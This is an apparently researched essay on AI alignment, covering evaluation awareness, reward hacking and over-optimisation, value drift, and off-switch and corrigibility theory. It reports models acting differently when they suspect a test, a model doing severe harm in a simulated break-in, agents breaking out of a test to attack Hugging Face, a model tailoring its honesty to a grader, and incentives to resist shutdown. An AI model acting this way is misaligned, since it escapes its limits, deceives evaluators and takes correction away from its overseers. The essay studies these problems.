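Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell a test from ordinary use. If a model has it, good behavior in tests is only a proxy for good behavior in ordinary use. Suppose a model recognizes 80% of tests, and misbehaves in 1% of the situations it takes for tests and 10% of those it takes for real. Testers will measure a misbehavior rate of (0.8 × 1%) + (0.2 × 10%) = 2.8%. If the model never mistakes ordinary use for a test, its actual rate there is 10%.

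Current models are fairly good at telling tests from actual use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models 746 records, 413 from tests and 333 from actual use, and asked up to five questions about each, such as whether its purpose was to get a useful result or to assess an AI system. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. Claude Opus 4.6 had the top score of 0.89, which means it would rate a randomly chosen test record as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one about 89% of the time. The newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each scored higher than the same company's older models.

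The models' judgments probably depend partly on style, because every judge tended to see conversations written by Claude models as more like real use. Li and colleagues treat their scores as an upper limit on what a model would notice without prompting, and they did not measure whether models act on what they notice.

Unprompted suspicion varies more. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Sonnet 4.5 voiced awareness of being tested 20% of the time early in training and 80% by the end. In *SayDo*, among episodes with visible reasoning, models voiced it in 19% of dangerous tasks that called for a single reply and 6% of those in which they controlled the robot step by step. Most of these cases came from one model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which behaved unsafely in 24% of the episodes where it voiced suspicion and 39% of the others. In another episode, however, a model reasoned that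 refusing might be the correct response in a simulated test, decided that the test "probably wants the pour done", and poured.

The DeepSeek comparison cannot show that suspicion caused the caution, since a more blatant danger may also look more like a test. Experiments that alter the suspicion itself are better evidence, but their results conflict. In a 2025 study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, Schoen and colleagues added or removed passages about being tested in models' written reasoning. According to *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), this changed how often the models took covert actions. Knecht and colleagues (2026) made similar changes to models with public weights and found at most small effects on the answers. Differences in the models or in what was measured could explain the conflict.

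Believing that a scene is artificial can also make behaviour worse. Anthropic rebuilt the Mythos 5 exercise as a simulation, with an automated tester that tried to draw out bad behaviour. Over 150 runs, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82%, compared with 31% for the newer Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after writing, correctly, that the environment was simulated. A test may therefore make a model look better than it is if the model expects to be judged, or worse if the model thinks it is only in a harmless simulation.

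*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that at least one outside evaluator has declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise the test. It also describes a possible remedy, in which Hua and colleagues (2025) trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test, then adjusted its internal activity until it behaved during tests as it did with real users. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found internal activity that distinguishes tests from ordinary use in all six models it examined, so other models may also have activity that could be adjusted this way. The method needs access to a model's internals, which outside testers often lack.

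### Should a system treat every scene as possibly real?

A system could be careful without believing that a scene is real. Suppose breaking into a real company does 500 units of harm and finishing an exercise is worth 1. Going ahead then makes sense only if the probability that the company is real is below 0.2%. At one point the researchers asked Mythos 5 for this probability, and it answered 5%. When they asked why it was continuing, it lowered the figure to 1–2% or less. On these invented stakes, even 1% is five times too high, so the model had reason to stop even while believing the company was probably simulated.

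Applying the same caution to every scene would make a system less useful. Security testers need a system that will attack a practice machine, and they cannot measure a model's capabilities if it always declines. Writers need one that will portray villains. A robot that responded to every cry as if it might be real would also be easier to lure away from the door it guards.

A better rule might depend on what the system is about to do. It should assume that something may be real before harming it, but require evidence that it is real before doing something drastic on its behalf. The robot would not strike a figure it takes for a dummy, or unlock the drug cabinet because a voice on a loudspeaker sounds desperate. It could still go and look, which would do little harm if the cry is fake, but in a real emergency the delay might do great harm.

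The rule also requires a system that is willing to check. *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (2026) examines whether models look for such evidence when looking is optional or has a downside. It draws on findings from behavioural economics that people avoid information that would make a preferred action harder to justify. Mythos 5 never systematically tested whether its internet was real. Willingness to check is not enough, though, because the internal research model did test this and still got it wrong.

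It may be easier for a system to judge whether it has permission to act than whether a scene is real. If it stays within the machines its instructions name, it does not have to work out which of the others are simulated. Anthropic thinks a clear statement of scope would probably have kept its models off the internet. When the researchers added one to Mythos 5's run, the model stopped at once in 90% of reruns if the statement was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% if three of its own turns had followed. Giving the internal research model an explicit option to end a broken task without penalty also helped. In every rerun with that option, it gave up within four turns of finding that its target was gone.

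Training can teach a system to stop at a legitimate obstacle, though Anthropic had doubts about the side effects. It made two versions of Mythos 5. One was trained on tasks with a legitimate obstacle, where it was rewarded only for accepting failure. The other was trained without these tasks and was also penalised for asking unnecessary clarifying questions. Employees found the second version much more usable, its alignment scores were only slightly worse, and there was weak evidence that the extra tasks made a model lazy. Anthropic chose the second version, but now considers leaving out the tasks a mistake. In a later comparison, a version trained on more of them had a median score of 2 for biased reasoning, against 4 for Mythos 5, on a scale from 1 (best) to 10 (worst).

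## Does greater capability make learned values more reliable or less?

In Anthropic's rebuilt break-in exercise, the newer models did severe harm less often than Mythos 5. The comparison doesn't show whether greater capability caused the difference, because the models may also differ in their safety training.

Greater capability has at least two opposing effects on the reliability of learned values. A more capable system has more accurate concepts, including of what people mean by "patient" or "happy", so fewer substitutes will satisfy its learned motivation. It also searches more widely for ways to satisfy that motivation, so it finds more of the substitutes that remain. Its values become more reliable only if its concepts improve faster than its search.

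### Which proxies can a system safely optimise?

Some proxies might be safe however hard a system optimises them. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, set out to find them. (The paper also appeared with "Gaming" instead of "Hacking" in its title.) They compare policies in pairs. A proxy and the true reward are hackable if some policy A scores higher than another policy B on the proxy but lower on the true reward:

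proxy(A) > proxy(B) and true(A) < true(B)

If no such pair exists, the proxy is unhackable, and a system that raises its proxy score can never lower its true score.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Suppose each clean room is worth 1 to the owner, but she rewards only the attic. Cleaning the attic then earns more reward than cleaning the other two rooms, although two clean rooms are worth more than one. If she rewards both the attic and the bedroom, the robot may still skip the kitchen, but a plan that earns more reward never leaves fewer rooms clean.

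This safety disappears if the robot can act at random. Suppose one policy cleans the attic on half the days and does nothing else, while another cleans the kitchen every day. The proxy gives the attic policy 0.5 a day and the kitchen policy 0, but they are worth 0.5 and 1 to the owner.

Skalse and colleagues prove that every useful but imperfect proxy has this problem if the available policies include an open set. An open set is a group of policies where each policy's probabilities can change slightly in any direction without taking it out of the group. When the policies include such a set, and the true reward doesn't value them all equally, the only unhackable proxies are those that value all the policies equally, which are useless, and those that rank them in the same order as the true reward.

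The reason is geometric. A policy's total reward is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each situation, with weights set by the reward function. If two sets of weights rank the policies differently, some small change in behaviour raises one sum and lowers the other. If the set of available policies is open, the system can make that change.

The theorem covers worlds with finitely many situations and actions, and rewards that depend only on the current situation and action. It assumes almost nothing else about how the world works. It still holds when the system is limited to policies within a fixed margin of the best. It doesn't hold when the system can choose only from a finite list of policies, because some imperfect but useful proxy is then always safe, like the reward for the attic and the bedroom.

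*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) confirms the theorem by a different route. It also finds that the exception for finite lists holds only if the policies do not all lie along a single line from one kind of behaviour to another. The paper extends the argument to systems that plan with a learned model of the world. If such a system can choose from a large set of policies, some policy will almost always look better than another in the model but turn out worse in reality. Even a finite list gives no guarantee against this, but the paper derives a planning horizon within which only small errors of this kind can occur. A more capable system probably has a more accurate model, which should lengthen that horizon, but it also tends to plan further ahead.

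These results show that a reversal exists, but Skalse and colleagues stress that this is far from showing that a system will find it. Their definition is also so strict that a dishwashing robot's reward counts as hackable because the robot could in principle solve climate change and earn nothing for it. Nobody expects a robot to do that while learning to wash dishes.

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) uses a looser definition, under which a system hacks its reward when optimisation makes it score lower on the true reward than a base policy, such as typical human driving. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that, under its conditions, a proxy corrected with feedback is not hackable in this sense. Imperfect proxies can therefore be useful, though people may have to keep correcting them.

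Capability matters because a more capable system finds more of the available policies. Skalse and colleagues describe a simulated cheetah from 2021 that learned to cartwheel and scored so far above earlier results that it broke the simulator. They also report that Pan and colleagues built proxies by hand for nine settings in 2022 and found reward hacking in five. In some experiments of that period, the true reward rose along with the proxy and then suddenly collapsed while the proxy kept rising, so someone watching the early part of the run would have had no reason to stop it.

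### What the proxy leaves out

When a proxy omits something people value, a more capable system can do more damage even without finding anything strange. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a world where people care about several attributes, but limited resources prevent all of them from being high at once. The robot's objective includes only some of these attributes.

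If the robot ever settles on a final state, every attribute omitted from its objective must be at its minimum. Otherwise, the robot could lower an omitted attribute slightly, spend the freed resources on one that its objective includes, and score higher.

In an invented example, a care robot on a hospital ward has 16 hours a day to divide among four tasks: fetching things, cleaning, conversation and helping patients to walk. Each task's benefit to patients is the square root of the hours the robot spends on it, so the first hour helps more than the eighth. The robot's makers reward it only for fetching and cleaning.

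| Hours on each rewarded task | Hours on each omitted task | Proxy score | True benefit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 6 | 2.8 | 7.7 |
| 4 | 4 | 4.0 | 8.0 |
| 6 | 2 | 4.9 | 7.7 |
| 8 | 0 | 5.7 | 5.7 |

A weak optimiser that stopped at four hours would have improved the ward. A better one continues until nobody talks to the patients.

In this example the loss is limited, because the robot can't spend less than zero hours on conversation. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also find the condition under which the loss has no limit. For any level of benefit, the achievable states that are at least that good must form a closed and bounded set. Roughly, this means that changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or bad. If this holds and the omitted attributes can fall far enough, then optimising any incomplete proxy eventually takes people below any given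 level of benefit, whatever algorithm the robot uses. The condition typically holds because each attribute has diminishing returns or because each further increase in it takes more resources.

They illustrate this with a system that recommends content to users. People care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, but the proxy includes only two of these. Whichever two the designers pick, the total value across all four eventually falls below its starting point.

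People can prevent the loss by changing the proxy as the robot works. A proxy built from whatever people care about most at a given moment is a good guide to small changes from that point, provided the robot doesn't waste resources. It stays a good guide only until the world has changed by a certain amount, so the robot must not change the world too quickly for people to react. If the ward robot takes a day to cause that much change, a daily check is enough. If a new model works ten times as fast, someone has to check every 2.4 hours. The new model's values are no worse, but people have less time to correct them.

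### The curve of over-optimisation

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured how language models' performance rises and then falls as they are optimized harder against a learned reward model. The GPT-3-family models it tested are now old, but this pattern still guides research.

Gao and colleagues needed too many measurements to pay for human judgements, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people and called its scores the gold reward. They used this model to compare pairs of answers, and trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on those comparisons. Then they optimised a language model against the smaller reward models and measured how the gold reward changed.

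They used ordinary reinforcement learning and a simpler method called best-of-n, in which the language model writes n answers and the software keeps the one with the highest proxy score. For best-of-n, the gold reward followed the formula

gold reward = d × (α − β × d)

Here d measures how far optimisation has moved the model's answers from what it originally produced. (It is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions.) The constant α is the early gain per unit of distance, and β is how quickly that gain wears off. With α at 1 and β at 0.1, the formula gives:

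| Distance d | 2 | 5 | 8 | 10 | 12 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gold reward | 1.6 | 2.5 | 1.6 | 0 | −2.4 |

The gold reward peaks at a distance of 5. At 10 the improvement is gone, and beyond that the answers are worse than with no optimisation.

These are round numbers for illustration. Choosing the best of 60,000 answers, the largest number Gao and colleagues tried, gives a distance of only about 3.2. Reaching 5 would take roughly 200 billion answers, so any peak they observed with this method came earlier. They chose the formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000 well.

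For reinforcement learning, log d replaces d inside the brackets. This method needed more distance both to improve the answers and to make them worse, so distances can't be compared directly across methods.

Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline to answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. If longer answers were usually better in that data, the reward model may learn that longer is always better. The researchers had seen optimised models write very long answers when people would have preferred short ones.

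Larger reward models had a smaller β, so optimisation spoiled the answers more slowly. More comparisons also helped once there were more than about 2,000. The size of the language model under training hardly mattered. A 6-billion-parameter model gained less than a 1.2-billion-parameter one because it started from a better level, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same distance.

This is modest evidence against the claim that smarter systems over-optimise more, because Gao and colleagues tried only two sizes of language model. They also thought their models were too weak to manipulate the reward model deliberately, and warned that the curves might not hold for models that can. Beigi and colleagues' programming models could predict which wrong solutions the tests would accept, which is at least a step towards such manipulation. Gao's experiment also left out mistakes by human judges,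 because a reward model defined what was correct.

Later work has mostly confirmed this pattern. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits methods that train a language model directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. Smaller models relied more on simple features such as length.

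Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how much the training data limits the gain. In their theory, the average improvement over the original model, in standard deviations of answer quality, is at most

√(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

K is the square of the distance d, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, further optimisation cannot raise this limit and risks a decline. The limit is 3.9 standard deviations if pM is 1,000 and 5.4 if pM is a million, so a thousand times as much data raises it by less than 40%.

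They tested the predicted pattern with a reward model of 70 billion parameters in place of people, up to 300,000 comparisons, and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. The pattern accounted for 97–99% of the variation. This is a little surprising, because the theory treats each answer's quality as independent of every other's, and a model with a good concept of quality should learn something about new answers from old ones. Perhaps proxies of this size have no such concept, or perhaps the logarithm comes from something the theory leaves out. Experiments with much larger proxies would help to decide between these explanations.

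The worst outcome in these experiments was a bad answer, but more capable systems could do greater harm. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) prove that, under certain conditions, sufficiently capable systems tend to bring about catastrophe when they pursue a fixed objective defined by outcomes in a complex environment. Under the same conditions, simple or even random behaviour is safe, so the danger comes from competence. An intermediate level of capability avoids the catastrophe and also produces valuable results, much as the best answers come at the peak of the curve.

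In 2022, Skalse and colleagues remarked that nobody had rigorously established that slight errors in a powerful system's reward could be catastrophic. Marklund and colleagues now have a proof, which they say applies to any objective that current industrial methods produce. That claim depends on how well the proof's conditions describe real systems and on the objective staying fixed. Developers who replace a reward model every few months do not quite meet the second condition, but a system that has already acted on the old objective may have done harm that the new one cannot undo.

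### When the substitute gets cheaper

The care robot that could either help real patients or run simulations shows another effect of capability. It chose simulations once they earned more than half the credit, because a simulation cost 3 units of effort and a patient 6. The threshold is the ratio of the two costs:

threshold = cost of a simulation / cost of helping a real patient

If better software reduces the effort a simulation takes to 0.6 units, the threshold falls to 0.1. With 60 units of effort, the robot can now either help 10 patients or run 100 simulations. A robot that gives simulations 20% of the credit used to choose the patients, because helping them scored 100 and the simulations scored 40. The simulations now score 200, so it chooses them, although its values have not changed.

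Progress could also make real help easier. If the effort of helping a patient also fell tenfold, from 6 to 0.6, the threshold would rise to 1 and the robot would have no reason to prefer simulations. The outcome therefore depends on whether helping or simulating gets easier faster. For a system made of software, simulating will probably get easier first, since lifting a patient still takes a machine with arms and a few minutes.

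Better concepts have the opposite effect, because they reduce the credit the robot gives simulations. If it learned to give them only 5%, it would choose the patients even though simulations now take fewer resources. But if the resources needed for a simulation, relative to those needed to help a patient, kept falling, the robot in this example would keep choosing the patients only if its concept also kept improving, so that the credit fell at least as fast.

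### Can a better concept keep up?

Software can learn from examples to recognise human faces and draw convincing new ones, even though nobody can write down a definition of a face. The researcher Katja Grace, among others, argues that better models learn concepts such as "human face" or "happiness" more accurately. If she is right, errors like the molecular smiley-faces in Yudkowsky's example should become less likely as AI improves. The experiments on over-optimisation give this view some support, since larger reward models withstood more optimisation and smaller models relied more on crude features.

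Language models also seem to handle strange cases well. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, an essay about a hypothetical brain-like AI, Byrnes expects readers to object that they can ask a chatbot whether a science-fiction scenario is an example of human flourishing and get a sensible answer. He replies that such scenarios are not really unfamiliar to a chatbot, because the internet is full of science fiction and people's reactions to it. Some situations are still truly unfamiliar, as today's world would be to an ancient Egyptian.

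A commenter on the essay thought this too pessimistic. Models such as Claude Opus already reason in detail about fairly unfamiliar situations, using moral intuitions that come from human writing and from training on a constitution. The commenter argued that much of human morality also comes from culture and argument, so a model could learn it the same way. Hardly anyone before the eighteenth century had utilitarian intuitions, yet some people now have strong ones because they have encountered the ideas often enough.

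However, a system that recognises ordinary cases well may still fail when an optimiser searches for extreme ones. Software that draws a convincing face only has to produce something like the faces it has seen. An optimiser looks for whatever scores highest, which may be unlike any of the examples. Byrnes mentions the hallucinatory pictures that result when software searches for the image that gets the highest score from an image classifier. This can happen even if the classifier sorts ordinary photographs well.

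A rough calculation shows how better recognition and wider search work against each other. A recogniser that errs on one picture in 10,000 accepts an average of 2 substitutes among 20,000 random candidates. A later system whose recogniser is 100 times as accurate, but which tries 1,000 times as many candidates, would find an average of 20, even though its concept is much better. If it tried only 10 times as many candidates, it would find an average of 0.2, so most such systems would find none.

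These figures are for a random search. A search that targets likely mistakes is worse for the recogniser. But most chatbots today stay close to familiar behaviour, so they try far fewer strange candidates than the number used in the calculation. Their good conduct is evidence that models learn human concepts well, though it is weaker evidence that a system pursuing the same concepts without restraint would behave well.

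Better concepts must also steer the system to be of help, as Herd and colleagues replied to Loosemore. Developers can help make this happen by using their most capable models as judges, which is one reason to expect greater capability to bring some improvement. However, these judges may share the blind spots of the systems they evaluate.

### New knowledge changes the meaning

So far the concept has had a right answer, and the system might miss it. New knowledge and technology also produce cases that people have never had to decide. Suppose a robot's concept of helping someone has two parts, making her more comfortable and doing what she wants, with weights w and 1 − w. On the ward these nearly always go together. If both are at 1, the score is 1 whatever w is, so ordinary experience can't reveal the right weight. Then somebody invents a treatment that makes people very comfortable and that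 they don't want. The score is now

w − (1 − w) = 2w − 1

Two robots behaved identically for years, but now the one with w at 0.6 favours the treatment and the one with w at 0.4 opposes it.

Byrnes describes the same problem with the concept of helpfulness. Talking an unhappy religious fundamentalist out of his faith might fit some of what people associate with helpfulness and clash with the rest. A person facing this case thinks it over and repeatedly checks how the possibility feels, using her innate social instincts. An AI's response would depend on its design. It might form a preference more or less at random, dislike every option and do nothing, or build new concepts to which it attaches no value.

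Byrnes thinks people underestimate this difficulty because of a kind of illusion. "Human flourishing" is largely a synonym for "good", so people who ask whether something counts as flourishing are really consulting their own sense of good and bad, and the concept naturally seems to them to extend well to new cases. An AI that learned the concept without human instincts has no such sense to consult. The commenter replies that models may have acquired a usable substitute from human writing. Nobody has shown how far that substitute extends, but chatbots do make sensible distinctions that their users had not thought of, so it clearly extends further than you would expect from Byrnes's account of the illusion alone.

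Some researchers hope to avoid the problem by giving an AI only precisely defined desires. Byrnes doesn't think this is obviously doomed, but he knows of no concept that would work. Such a concept would have to stay precise in every future the AI could bring about, be safe for a powerful system to pursue single-mindedly, and still be useful enough to help protect society from dangerous AIs. The concept of a diamond, an example from Herd and colleagues, is fairly precise, but an AI that cared only about diamonds wouldn't be useful.

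### Freeze the values or keep correcting them?

If new knowledge keeps changing what a value means, designers might let the system keep learning its values. Herd and colleagues conclude that this trades one danger for another. Hard-wired goals cannot drift through learning and are harder to hack, but they lose their meaning as the system learns more about the world. Flexible, human-like motivation survives such changes better, but it can drift, and the system may hack its own motivation or its picture of the world.

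They leave open the choice between hard-wired goals and human-like motivation. They point out that even if hard-wired goals proved somewhat safer, such a system may be so difficult to build that competitive pressure rules it out. In favour of human-like motivation, they say that most people, given nearly unlimited power, would probably improve life for others dramatically. That is a generous guess about people, and a machine would copy human motivation only in part.

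Byrnes reaches much the same dilemma by considering how an AI learns. He expects a brain-like AI to have two learning processes. One improves its knowledge without changing its desires, as when someone learns that Kampala is the capital of Uganda. The other changes its desires, as when someone tries a new activity, enjoys it and wants to do it again. The AI needs to keep learning about the world, but its designers could slow or stop the changes to its desires.

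If a system's desires keep changing, they match the reward function more and more closely, including its mistakes. Where human feedback is part of the reward, the system eventually finds that it can force people to give good feedback by kidnapping their families. If the desires stop changing, the system is left with whatever it wanted at that moment, which may depend on the order of its training or even on chance. As the world changes, it becomes less and less clear how those desires apply.

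Feedback from people can make further learning safer, at least for a while. Under simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues calculated what a developer gains by collecting new comparisons and retraining the reward model in k rounds, instead of optimising against one reward model throughout. In the reinforcement-learning formula, the gold reward rises by

β × d × log k

With β at 0.1 and d at 5, four rounds add about 0.7. As the Pong experiment suggested, fresh judgements correct errors about unfamiliar behaviour, but they don't correct the judges' mistakes or the system's influence on the judges.

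Engineers often stop training early to prevent a model from fitting accidental patterns in its training data. Byrnes doubts that this would work for desires, because the system would have to learn the good desires before the bad ones. He expects a system to learn to seem honest before it learns to be honest, in which case stopping early would preserve the worse motive.

His tentative preference is to block only some changes, in some situations. He discusses several ways of doing this:

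- **Inserting a desire.** Engineers could look inside the system for a concept such as human flourishing, make it a very strong desire, and prevent any other desire from becoming as strong.
- **Avoiding temptation.** The system itself could stay away from experiences that would change it for the worse, as Byrnes avoids cigarettes because he doesn't want to become addicted.
- **Learning only in company.** The system could adjust its feelings about people only while people are present, and keep acting on those feelings when they are not.

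He thinks compassion works in the last of these ways. He imagines an all-powerful being that offers him small benefits for harming distant aliens he will never meet. Even though nobody would find out, he would refuse to destroy a planet to get his wife a cup of bubble tea, because he finds the thought of the aliens' suffering unpleasant in itself. A system whose reward depends only on visible behaviour would learn from each undetected harm that harm is rewarded. People mostly don't unlearn compassion this way, because they don't take the victims' absence as evidence that the victims don't matter.

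This preference has weaknesses, and Byrnes admits several of them. He offers no plan, calls the choice "pick your poison", and has become more pessimistic about inserting a desire since he proposed it in 2023. An inserted concept still has to extend to cases nobody foresaw. Avoiding temptation, like the present-goal rule, protects bad desires just as well as good ones.

A system that learns about people only in their presence can still draw lessons about them from a recording or a simulated patient if it mistakes one for a real person. The human example is also less reassuring than it looks, because compassion that updates only in the presence of others evidently doesn't guarantee that they come to matter. As the commenter pointed out, people lived beside slaves for most of history, saw their suffering every day, and mostly did not object. A good deal of argument seems to have helped change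 people's minds eventually.

Developers of chatbots can also limit how far training moves a model's behaviour from a trusted starting point. Aouad and colleagues' budget K is one such limit. Byrnes thinks this approach cannot solve his problem, because he expects powerful AI to need strategies that nobody has tried, if only to compete with less cautious systems. A limit like this restricts behaviour rather than desires, but it may be enough for a system that doesn't need unfamiliar strategies.

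Researchers disagree about how badly a system with frozen values would fail. Some expect human extinction, while others expect gradual decline, philosophical mistakes, or a future that is good but much less good than it could have been. Byrnes leans towards blatant failure, partly because he thinks many common-sense ideas of what is good are too confused to survive better understanding. He concedes that this is "a vibe, without much of a crisp argument underneath it".

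## How much capability can a system with partly reliable values be given?

A robot's skill is separate from its power to act. A care robot might know as much medicine as a consultant and still have no key to the drug cabinet. A hospital can therefore decide which doors it can open without first settling how badly the robot's values might fail.

The robot's power depends on which tools it can use, how long it acts before a person checks on it, how many places it works in, and whether anyone can undo its mistakes. Suppose it makes 200 decisions a day and makes a mistake in one out of 1,000 because of its values. A single robot then makes a mistake about every five days, and a nurse can usually put things right. If the same software runs on 500 wards, it makes 100 mistakes a day. If one in 100 of those can't be undone, somebody suffers lasting harm every day on average, even though the robot's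 values are no worse. The copies would also tend to fail in the same situations, because they share the same mistaken value.

The effect of limits on a system's power depends on its skill, because a skilled system can turn a small permission into a large one. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had been given a test to take, and they found their own way out of it. Developers therefore also need protections that address the system's motives and methods.

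### Asking before acting

Alan Turing suggested in a 1951 radio talk that people might keep intelligent machines subservient by turning off the power at strategic moments. But the computer scientist Stuart Russell has pointed out that a robot can't fetch the coffee if it has been switched off. Almost any goal therefore gives a robot a reason to stop people from turning it off.

In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) looked for a robot without that reason. The robot in their game has a plan, and it can carry out the plan without consulting anyone, switch itself off, or announce the plan and wait. If it waits, a human either lets it continue or switches it off. The robot wants what is good for the human but is unsure what the plan is worth to her.

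Suppose the care robot wants to take a patient for a walk. It is 80% confident that the walk is worth 10 to her, but there is a 20% chance that it is worth −20 because of a heart problem that a nurse would know about. Being switched off is worth 0. Going ahead is worth (0.8 × 10) − (0.2 × 20) = 4 on average. Asking a nurse who always decides correctly is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8, because the nurse would switch the robot off whenever the walk would do harm. The robot therefore prefers not to disable its off switch.

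Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that this holds in general. If the human decides rationally, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the plan could turn out well or badly. But the robot has to treat the human's decision as information about the plan. If it treated the nurse's use of the switch as a random event, it would gain nothing by waiting.

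Real nurses make mistakes, and these change the result:

| Robot's confidence in the walk | Go ahead without asking | Ask a nurse who is always right | Ask a nurse who is wrong one time in ten |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 80% | 4 | 8 | 6.8 |
| 90% | 7 | 9 | 7.9 |
| 98% | 9.4 | 9.8 | 8.8 |

With the fallible nurse, the robot stops asking at a confidence of about 95%. Sometimes that is the right outcome. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the toddler a big red off switch. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a similar result in a version where the human sends the robot a signal about her preferences. When the human is imperfectly rational, the robot leaves the switch alone only if it is uncertain about those preferences.

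In simulations, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence it had. Additional doubt made it more willing to wait but less useful, so designers can't solve this by making the robot as unsure as possible. The loss of usefulness was greater when the robot had more actions to choose from, as capable systems increasingly do.

### When the robot is confident and wrong

The table assumes the robot's confidence is justified. A robot that is 98% confident and right 98% of the time does little harm by skipping the nurse. If it is 98% confident but right only half the time, it will make the same calculation and go ahead with walks she would have stopped.

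Learning makes the problem harder because it is supposed to make the system more confident. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* argues that a system uncertain about its ideal target would do better to learn the target by observing people than to let them shut it down. Once it has learned the target, they know nothing more that is useful to it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem in their own model, where the robot can learn only from the human's decision. If it had another source of information, it might disable its off switch, learn what it wanted to know, and then decide.

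Whether it matters that a system stops deferring to people depends on what it has learned. If it has learned what people want, it can reasonably overrule a tired nurse. But people need the off switch mainly in case the learning has gone wrong, and then the system's confidence is no reassurance. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) reports a debate about whether an end to deference is desirable or a flaw.

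The system also has to be uncertain about the right things. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) jokes about an AI that intends to fill the universe with paperclips in humans' favourite colour but isn't quite sure what that colour is. It would ask people many questions about colour while remaining certain that it should make paperclips. Similarly, the care robot could ask every patient how she takes her tea while remaining certain that a simulated patient counts as a patient.

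Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, works out what a single programming error can do to a cooperative value learner, a robot that treats its human partner's wishes as unknown. The system chooses between a safe plan worth 1 and a risky plan that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. Only the human knows which, and she advises the system. In 10% of cases, the programmers have made a sign error that leads the system to believe the bad outcome is worth 54, so it takes the risky plan whatever she advises. The plan turns out badly in half of these cases, or 5% of all cases, which contributes −2.5 to the average. The other cases contribute at most 1.45, so the average is negative and the human would do better without the system.

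An off switch doesn't help, because the faulty system expects a reward of 54 for ignoring it. If the programmers instead hard-code obedience to a shutdown order, the human can make the arrangement worthwhile by always advising the safe plan and ordering a shutdown if the system takes the other one. This strategy is worth 1 in the 90% of cases where the system works and 0 otherwise, or 0.9 on average.

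Carey's sign error is only an example, and he notes that a wrong starting belief would cause the same trouble. He argues persuasively that the theorems about deference assume the system's uncertainty covers everything that could be wrong with it, whereas people want an off switch for when something else has already failed. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) adds that an agent might not value learning, or might value it without being certain that it would learn people's actual preferences. *Human Control* (2023) proves that a cooperative learner will obey a shutdown request under certain conditions, but these include a human who never asks for shutdown needlessly and a system that knows everything the human has observed, and a busy ward is unlikely to meet either.

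### A stop button that doesn't depend on the goal

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) treats shutdown as an instruction whose value does not depend on the system's task, much as an emergency stop on a factory machine works the same way whatever the machine is making. The system should be easy to turn off, should not block the off switch or press it itself, and should otherwise do its job well.

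Hard-coding satisfies the first requirement only if the system can't avoid the button. When Carey gives the faulty system a route around the point where the human can order a shutdown, it takes the detour and the average becomes negative again. He then tries two ways of rewarding the system for accepting shutdown. If the reward is large, the system shuts itself down every time and never does any work. If the reward equals what the system would have received by continuing, which is called utility indifference, the outcome depends on trivial details. The system remains obedient if the detour is slightly worse than the ordinary route, but it avoids the button if the detour brings a small benefit, perhaps because the button's parts are useful for something else.

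*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) gives a more general reason for these failures. It considers an agent that adds up a single stream of reward. The agent can be switched off, which makes its reward 0 from then on, or it can rewire itself to receive a constant reward more than twice the normal maximum. No reward function makes such an agent meet all the usual criteria for accepting correction. The present-goal rule described earlier would remove the incentive to rewire, but a robot following it would still have a reason to avoid being switched off.

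The proposed remedy is to keep several objectives separate and rank them, so that the system considers its task only after satisfying the safety objectives, and no amount of completed work can outweigh a stop order. If the objectives were instead added into a single total, with obeying a stop order worth 100 and each completed ward round worth 1, the prospect of 101 rounds would outweigh obedience. But a robot that follows a ranking might refuse to fetch water if doing so raised the chance of missing a stop order by one in a billion. Designers would need to set a threshold below which the robot ignores such risks, and the robot would have to estimate small risks well.

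Developers could also train obedience directly. *The Veto Variable* (2026) credits Paul Christiano with the idea that rewarding deference and penalising attempts to avoid shutdown would plausibly produce a stable disposition to accept correction. This could work even if the robot has the wrong theory of human preferences, but the disposition must survive outside training. The OpenAI model in the experiments by Højmark and colleagues adjusted its honesty to what it believed a grader rewarded. A model that learned deference the same way might stop deferring when it thinks no grader is present.

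### A good action instead of the best one

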